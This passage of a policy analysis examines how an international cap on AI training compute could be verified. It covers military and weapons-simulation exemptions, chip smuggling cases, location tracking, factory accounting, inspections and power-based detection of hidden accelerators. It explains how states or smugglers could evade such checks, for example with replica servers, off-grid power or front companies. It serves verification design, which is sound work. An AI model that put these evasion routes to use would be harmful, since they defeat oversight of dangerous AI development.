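Monitored training still gives a rival's inspectors some information, possibly including a model's size and general design, which a skilled adversary could use to look for weaknesses. To limit this, the verifier would have to check only the amount of computation and the results of any agreed safety tests, and the military could save its most sensitive changes for the adaptation stage.

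Where training happens also matters. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, but *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the Army has offered developers land for commercial data centers at nine of its bases. Foreign inspectors would find it much harder to get into a civilian data center on a base like Fort Bragg.

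Models may also outgrow the pods. If the best model in five years has 60 trillion weights, a rack sized for 6 trillion will not hold it. The agreement reduces this risk because its limit on training also limits how fast models grow. Under the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, new models would be far smaller than the largest ones already in service. A looser agreement that allowed steady growth would need larger pods from time to time.

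Militaries also have their own reasons to avoid the largest models. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told Harper's conference audience that the department lacks computing capacity and has to choose models of the right size for each job to reduce the cost of inference.

### Nuclear-weapons simulation

The United States no longer tests nuclear weapons by exploding them, and relies partly on computer simulations to judge whether they still work. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, runs these simulations on AMD accelerators that can also train AI models.

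A simulation of this kind divides space into small cells, and each chip calculates what happens in its own region. After every step, each chip sends its neighbours the results along their shared boundaries. Suppose each chip handles a cube of 400 cells on a side and sends ten 8-byte values for every cell on the surface. A pod of 16 chips, arranged in a block, must then send out about 512 megabytes per step.

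If the arithmetic takes a tenth of a second, capping the link at 1 gigabit makes the simulation about 40 times as slow, so a week's work would take nine months. A cap of 1 megabit makes it about 40,000 times as slow, and the same work would take nearly 800 years. The low-communication methods that help training do not help much here, because the physics comes out wrong when a region is computed ahead without current data from its neighbours.

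Leaving the fast links in place creates a serious loophole. Suppose a machine like El Capitan has 44,000 accelerators, each averaging 40 percent of an H100's top speed on 16-bit numbers. It would exceed the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in 16 hours, reach 10^26 in a little over two months, and finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in 11 months.

Inspectors could make an exception for weapons simulation by leaving the links inside the machine uncapped and instead capping the rate at which data enters or leaves the building. Training a large model on 10 trillion tokens requires about 40 terabytes of text, which would take ten years to enter at 1 megabit a second. A weapons simulation probably needs much less input, and its enormous outputs could stay inside for analysis. But 40 terabytes also fits on one large solid-state drive, so guards would have to search everyone and everything entering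 the building, and the laboratory may object to foreign guards more than almost any other site would. The cap would also do less to prevent reinforcement learning, because the machine can generate much of that training data itself.

**Chips that are weak at AI arithmetic.** A chip could be fast at the 64-bit arithmetic that simulations need and no faster at the shorter numbers that AI training uses. Scher and Thiergart suggest that monitoring exclude chips unsuitable for AI, as American export controls do. If each of the 44,000 chips did 60 trillion operations a second whatever the length of the numbers, again at 40 percent efficiency, the machine would need three years to reach 10^26 FLOP and 15 years for a training run the size of Grok 4's. It would still pass the draft's ceiling in 11 days. The weakness would have to be built into the silicon, since owners have defeated locks in firmware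 and fuses. Designing such a chip takes years, and its maker could not sell it to AI companies to recover the cost.

The parties could let each nuclear state keep one simulation computer with fast links and count its full AI speed against the host's allowance. The 44,000 chips in the example would use up 44,000 H100-equivalents if each matched an H100. This approach requires no access to secret programs and prevents a state from claiming that ten machines are weapons computers, but the state could still train a model on the one machine it keeps.

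The training limit determines which option is tolerable. If the agreement forbids only runs above 10^27 FLOP, a counted machine would need almost two years to break it, and other states might accept that. If the limit is 10^24 FLOP, the same machine could break it overnight. The most realistic compromise is probably to count existing computers, control what enters and leaves their buildings, and require their successors to use chips that are weak at AI arithmetic. A state that wanted the draft's full strictness would have to ask its rival to switch off existing machines, and might have to switch off its own.

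### Demand in wartime

A pool of capped machines that is large enough in peacetime may be too small in a war. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026, and the war with Iran helped push the number past 100,000 by September. Stanley told Harper that the department has often underestimated how long wars last and now has to prepare for fights of 90, 120 or 180 days.

Capped pods are fairly easy to add, because inference needs no connection between them. A military could keep spare pods under seal and switch them on in a crisis without asking anyone. At New Carlisle's cost of roughly $50,000 per H100-equivalent, 50 spare racks would cost about $450 million, or 1 percent of the $46.0 billion the Pentagon requested. The military could also pause office chat to free racks for more urgent work. The spare pods must count toward the ceiling on the pool, since the owner could uncap them along with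 the rest.

Civilian data centers are another reserve, and the American government already treats some of them as military assets. When a lawsuit accused AI data centers in Mississippi of operating illegally and polluting the area, the Justice Department replied that national security required them (Terrill, 2026, *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury*). Commercial and secret computing are also moving closer together in peacetime. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan to run a commercial AI cloud inside secure data centers for intelligence and defense agencies.

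An agreement could let a state move civilian racks into its exempted pool in an emergency, provided it fitted the limiters first and told the other parties how many racks it was taking. Without those conditions, a state could use any emergency to remove large connected clusters from monitoring.

These arrangements suit a war against a third country, like the one with Iran. In a war between the United States and China, each would almost certainly expel the other's inspectors, and both would want to train new models as fast as they could. Military planners will therefore ask how quickly they could uncap their own pool. According to Graham, the Pentagon's top AI officer has answered calls for a slowdown by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". Officials who think this way will accept even a mutual cap only if they believe the other side would need at least as long to remove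 its limiters as they would.

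## Keeping uncapped chips out of the exempted pool

A state could train a forbidden model without removing its limiters by bringing ordinary accelerators into an exempted building or running them at an undeclared site. Every seal on its capped pods would stay intact. The smuggling of American AI chips into China suggests how hard this would be to prevent, because the buyers got accelerators past a government trying to stop them.

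### The record of smuggling

On 8 December 2026 the US Justice Department announced charges against a Chinese electronics executive in a case that already involved employees of the American server maker Super Micro Computer. Prosecutors allege that the executive used front companies to hide orders of Nvidia-equipped servers for customers in China, some with ties to the Chinese military, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that the executive allegedly acted for Megaspeed, which was an Nvidia partner.

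The group allegedly used replicas to pass American inspections after the real servers had gone to China. Prosecutors have yet to prove this at trial, but a cheating host could similarly move the accelerators from a capped pod to a secret site, leave replicas behind and still pass a count of serial numbers. Inspectors would also need to check hardware fingerprints or power use.

In a separate case, federal authorities arrested a California technology company owner accused of helping to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers to China (Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*). Companies also transfer chips through ordinary business. A CBS News investigation, summarised in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced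 chips to firms in Southeast Asia. Each sale or lease makes it harder to tell who is using the chips.

Prosecutions reveal only the minimum amount of smuggling, since undetected cases are not prosecuted. Even the seller may not know the total, or may not admit it. A letter to Nvidia from the Senate Banking Committee cites a November 2025 interview in which the company's chief executive said there was no diversion.

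### American laws and tools for locating chips

The main proposal in Congress is the Chip Security Act. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require that exported AI chips have some mechanism for showing whether anyone has diverted them (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The department could choose among site inspections, statements from companies and signals from the chips. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that the inspections need only be "periodic", which could give a company time to move incriminating equipment. The replica servers suggest this worry is reasonable.

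Republicans want to attach new chip restrictions to the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress almost always passes. Congress was still considering legislation on 3 December, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

The industry disagrees about whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them, though the staff put nothing in writing (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)).

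Signal-based tracking relies on timing. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with its secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2.

A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server, or about 1,000 if the signal went through optical fibre. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer. Delays measured from enough servers can confirm which country the chip is in, but seldom which building. The method locates only the chip's key, which somebody may have extracted and moved elsewhere.

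Nvidia has built optional software that uses such delays, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. Tim Fist, a policy researcher, told Reuters that location checks would at least separate chips very likely in the right place from those worth investigating. Foster also wants chips not to start without a valid licence, which Reuters describes as harder to build.

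These checks are poorly suited to the exempted pool itself, because they would require a classified data center to respond to outside messages. They would be more useful for every other chip in the country. If a civilian accelerator stopped responding and was not on the list for a sealed pod, inspectors would know to ask where it was. But the Chip Security Act covers only exported chips, not those the American military buys at home or any that China makes for itself.

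A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Chinese AI companies have been trying to rent Nvidia-powered computers outside China. Another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department stop them. A military with capped machines at home could likewise rent uncapped ones in a third country, unless the agreement required cloud companies there to check their customers.

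### How few chips are enough

Suppose 1,000 H100s run at 40 percent of their top speed on 16-bit numbers. Together they perform

1,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10^17 FLOP a second,

and reach the draft agreement's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days. The table gives rounded numbers for larger runs at the same efficiency.

| Training run | H100s to finish in a month | H100s to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|
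| 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 | 80 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 | 800 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 | 8,000 |
| Grok 4 (5 × 10^26 FLOP) | 500,000 | 40,000 |

A thousand H100s fit in 125 ordinary eight-chip servers, and six modern racks provide the same computing power. At New Carlisle's price of about $50,000 per H100-equivalent, which includes the building, the $300 million in the California case would pay for about 6,000 H100-equivalents. Those chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in five days. One smuggling operation of that size would defeat the draft's ceiling, but the chips would need almost seven years for a training run like Grok 4's.

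### From the factory to the pod

A cap controls chips that are already monitored. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as a separate job from bringing every new chip into monitoring and from finding the existing chips outside it. They consider new chips the more manageable problem because few companies can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, produces almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

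Inspectors at those factories could keep accounts in which

working chips made = chips installed + chips in storage or transit + chips destroyed.

A factory could divert good chips by reporting them as scrap. If it made a million good accelerators a year, misreporting 0.1 percent of them would give it the thousand needed for a run of 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors should therefore watch the scrap being destroyed. They can also compare the number of finished accelerators with memory deliveries, since each accelerator model uses a fixed amount of memory.

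Permanent inspectors have a precedent in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed full-time staff at every American nuclear power plant since 1978 (Scher, 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). Inspectors at a chip factory would have to include foreigners for rival governments to believe their reports.

The next safeguard after the factory is a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who holds each chip. Koopmanschap and Barten would track chips through testing, packaging and installation, and refuse transfers out of the monitored system by default. In practice, each carrier would sign for sealed crates, and the recipient would check the contents against the factory's list. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that stealing chips in transit becomes more attractive as fewer are needed for a violation.

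The recipient would then record each chip's identity, owner, location and pod in a registry. The draft agreement requires updates to its cluster register at least every 90 days. That is too slow for tracking chip movements, since a thousand stray H100s could finish three runs of 10^24 FLOP between updates. An owner should report a move before it happens.

A separate line of capped products would make the registry easier to enforce. Manufacturers could sell militaries only fixed sets, with their own casing, serial numbers and cryptographic keys. Any ordinary accelerator in an exempted building would then be a violation, and inspectors would not have to find out what it had been running. If the host instead puts limiters around ordinary accelerators, the capped and uncapped chips are identical, and inspectors can tell them apart only by the registry, the cabling and the seals.

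### Gates and challenge inspections

All equipment for an exempted site could pass through one of the jointly monitored gates that Scher and Thiergart suggest. Inspectors or their instruments could scan every crate entering or leaving that could hold a server, and check any accelerators inside against the registry. Someone who carried in three accelerators a day would need 11 months to collect a thousand, and would still have to get the servers and cooling equipment past the gate.

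A gate does nothing about undeclared sites. An agreement could cover those by copying the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher describes as letting inspectors visit any facility in any member state at short notice, with no right of refusal. No state has ever requested such a visit. A request is effectively an accusation, and if inspectors find nothing, the accuser may have exposed an intelligence source for no benefit. An agreement could reduce this problem by giving each side a yearly quota of visits that need no explanation, as New START did with its 18 inspections at declared bases.

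A host could still refuse or delay an inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as evidence of a violation, as nuclear inspectors do, or as a violation itself. Delay is harder to punish, and it could give the host time to remove the hardware. A crew could probably load 125 servers onto trucks within a day or two, and a 100-chip data center in a shipping container could leave in minutes. Inspectors would have to watch the exits from the moment they arrived, then look for things that are harder to remove, such as heavy power cables and cooling pipes leading to an empty room. They would not need access to any computer, because they would only be checking that there were no accelerators.

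### Power and heat

Accelerators need electricity around the clock and turn nearly all of it into heat. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) calculates the load an electricity company would see from a hidden group of 16 H100s. The servers draw about 1 kilowatt per chip in practice, and cooling adds roughly 60 percent, so the group uses 26 kilowatts, as much as about 20 American homes.

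A group with its own electricity meter would be easy to notice. Only 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kilowatts, and most of those use far more during the day than at night. In a sample of 796 larger buildings, Parshall found only six whose average use was typically above 90 percent of their peak. A training site would exceed that level unless its owner left the chips idle for much of the day.

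Utilities already find loads of this size. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates that they did this at 4,000 sites, each drawing 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering each part of its network with the total on its customers' meters and cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

Chips behind the meter of a larger business are harder to find. Parshall assumes that a hidden group of chips would be noticeable if it drew more power than a fifth of its host's normal load, which leaves about 235,000 American sites that could conceal 16 chips. Inspectors would have to visit these sites at random. The table shows how many visits a year would give them a 95 percent chance of finding at least one group within two years, if they found the chips every time they visited the right building.

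| Secret training run | Sites of 16 chips | Visits a year | Sites of 2,048 chips | Visits a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,000 | 1 | 330 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,600 | 1 | 330 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 270 | 12 | 77 |

For comparison, the American workplace-safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year. Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more sites. On the same assumptions, a run of 10^24 FLOP needs only two sites of 16 chips, and inspectors would need to make about 90,000 visits a year. If small groups can also hide at very large hosts, the visits in the first column rise to about 40,000, 6,700 and 800.

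Satellites can find larger sites without anyone's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, which use about 10 megawatts, are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them, because they need rows of cooling towers that are unusual for a building that size. A site a tenth as large can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and a site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container. In the one study behind the 10-megawatt figure, a program that searched satellite images found every data center above that size and missed all four below it.

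### Why a military is harder to check

Parshall's estimates apply to a private group in a country whose government wants to catch it. Parshall assumes that the electricity data have not been falsified and ignores off-grid power. When the government itself is cheating, it may control the utility, and its armed forces have large, closed sites that are ideal for hiding chips. A base that draws an average of 10 megawatts could hide about 1,200 H100s in a fifth of its load, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in less than a month.

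Many bases can also generate their own power. A thousand H100s with cooling need about 1.6 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 litres of diesel a day, which is one large tanker truck every three days. Those deliveries would look odd at an office building, but not at an air base. Generators give off extra heat that a satellite's thermal camera might detect, but the images could not show what the generators were powering.

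If the base has a declared exempted data center, inspectors could use a better check there. They could compare the electricity entering the site with what its sealed pods and cooling use, and ask the host to explain any difference. Parshall suggests combining measurements in a similar way. The readings would have to be totals over weeks or months, because more detailed ones would reveal more about the work than a military is likely to allow. Parshall cites work by Kimpson and colleagues showing that changes in a site's power use over time can distinguish training from inference.

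Procurement is also hard to monitor. A smuggler has to deceive customs officers and banks, but a defense ministry can buy chips through front companies with a secret budget and its own government's help. Its financial records are therefore poor evidence, and inspectors have to start from the chip factory's output instead.

That depends on access to the factories, some of which belong to the states under inspection. Scher lists Intel, China's SMIC, TSMC and Samsung among the few companies that make leading-edge chips. Koopmanschap and Barten would shut any factory that inspectors cannot track. They think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex to hide. But they do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. A known factory making extra chips for its own country's army seems a more likely problem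 than a hidden factory.

Secrecy laws also discourage witnesses. A technician who told a foreign inspector about a classified data center would probably face prison. Scher suggests anonymous reporting channels, asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A state that violates a treaty may never pay a fine, so the other parties would have to fund the rewards.

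The agreement could also require each party to make it legal to report that undeclared accelerators exist at a given place. The report would go only to the agreement's inspectors and contain nothing about the work done there. Scher cites a partial precedent from 1973, when the CIA's director ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. A government that had decided to cheat might not honour this legal protection, but it would still have to worry that anyone it told about the accelerators might report them. It might not have to tell many people. Parshall estimates that one or two full-time technicians could maintain 130 small sites, though electricians and building staff might also notice the equipment.

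### Where exempted machines should go

Harack and colleagues advise keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites, which has several advantages for an exempted pool. A separate compound can have its own gate, fence and electricity supply, so inspectors can account for everything that enters. They can also arrive quickly, because the host doesn't have to hide aircraft or submarines first. If the agreement bans large groups of accelerators from all other military sites, finding a single rack at one of them is enough to prove a violation.

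Militaries have reasons to prefer their bases to a few isolated compounds. Bases already have guards, secure communications and staff with clearances. Isolated compounds would be easy targets in a war, and the enemy's inspectors would know their locations. Some computing also has to be near the fighting. The US Army's plan to put commercial data centers on nine bases would mix commercial and military computing instead of keeping the two apart, and would make it easy to explain the power lines and cooling equipment of any hidden military machines nearby.

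A reasonable compromise is to spread the pool across several fenced compounds, each at the edge of a base with its own road and meter, so that one attack could not destroy it all. The main limit of any siting rule is that it improves checks only on the declared machines. The rest of the base stays closed except to challenge inspections.

### How much could stay hidden

The best public estimate of untracked chips comes from Epoch AI's data on who owns the world's AI chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten use to set a rough upper bound. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips, or 5 percent of the total, unaccounted for.

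That figure is global and rests partly on judgment. It also describes who owns the chips, which does not establish where they are. The large data centers that Epoch has located contain only 15 percent of the chips, although Epoch did not look for smaller data centers.

No single state is likely to have all the missing chips in one place. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents together would be difficult, but they cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000. At 40 percent efficiency, a site with 10,000 could reach 10^25 FLOP in a month, and one with 100,000 could finish a training run on the scale of Grok 4 in about five months.

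How complete a national count must be depends on the training limit. If China has 1.12 million chips and each equals an H100, the 40,000 needed to match Grok 4's training compute in a year are 3.6 percent of the total. A careful registry could probably reveal a gap that large. The 80 chips needed to reach 10^24 FLOP in a year are only 0.007 percent, and broken chips, lost paperwork and typing errors would produce larger gaps even in an honest country.

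Intelligence agencies may find more than these estimates suggest, since the estimates rely on public information. New chips are easier to track than old ones, so most of the uncertainty comes from accelerators that a state already owned when it joined. If factory tracking works, that hidden stock cannot grow, and it will shrink as chips fail and the host runs out of spares. But better training methods would make the remaining chips more useful. If training efficiency tripled each year, a hidden site that lost a tenth of its chips annually would still become more dangerous.
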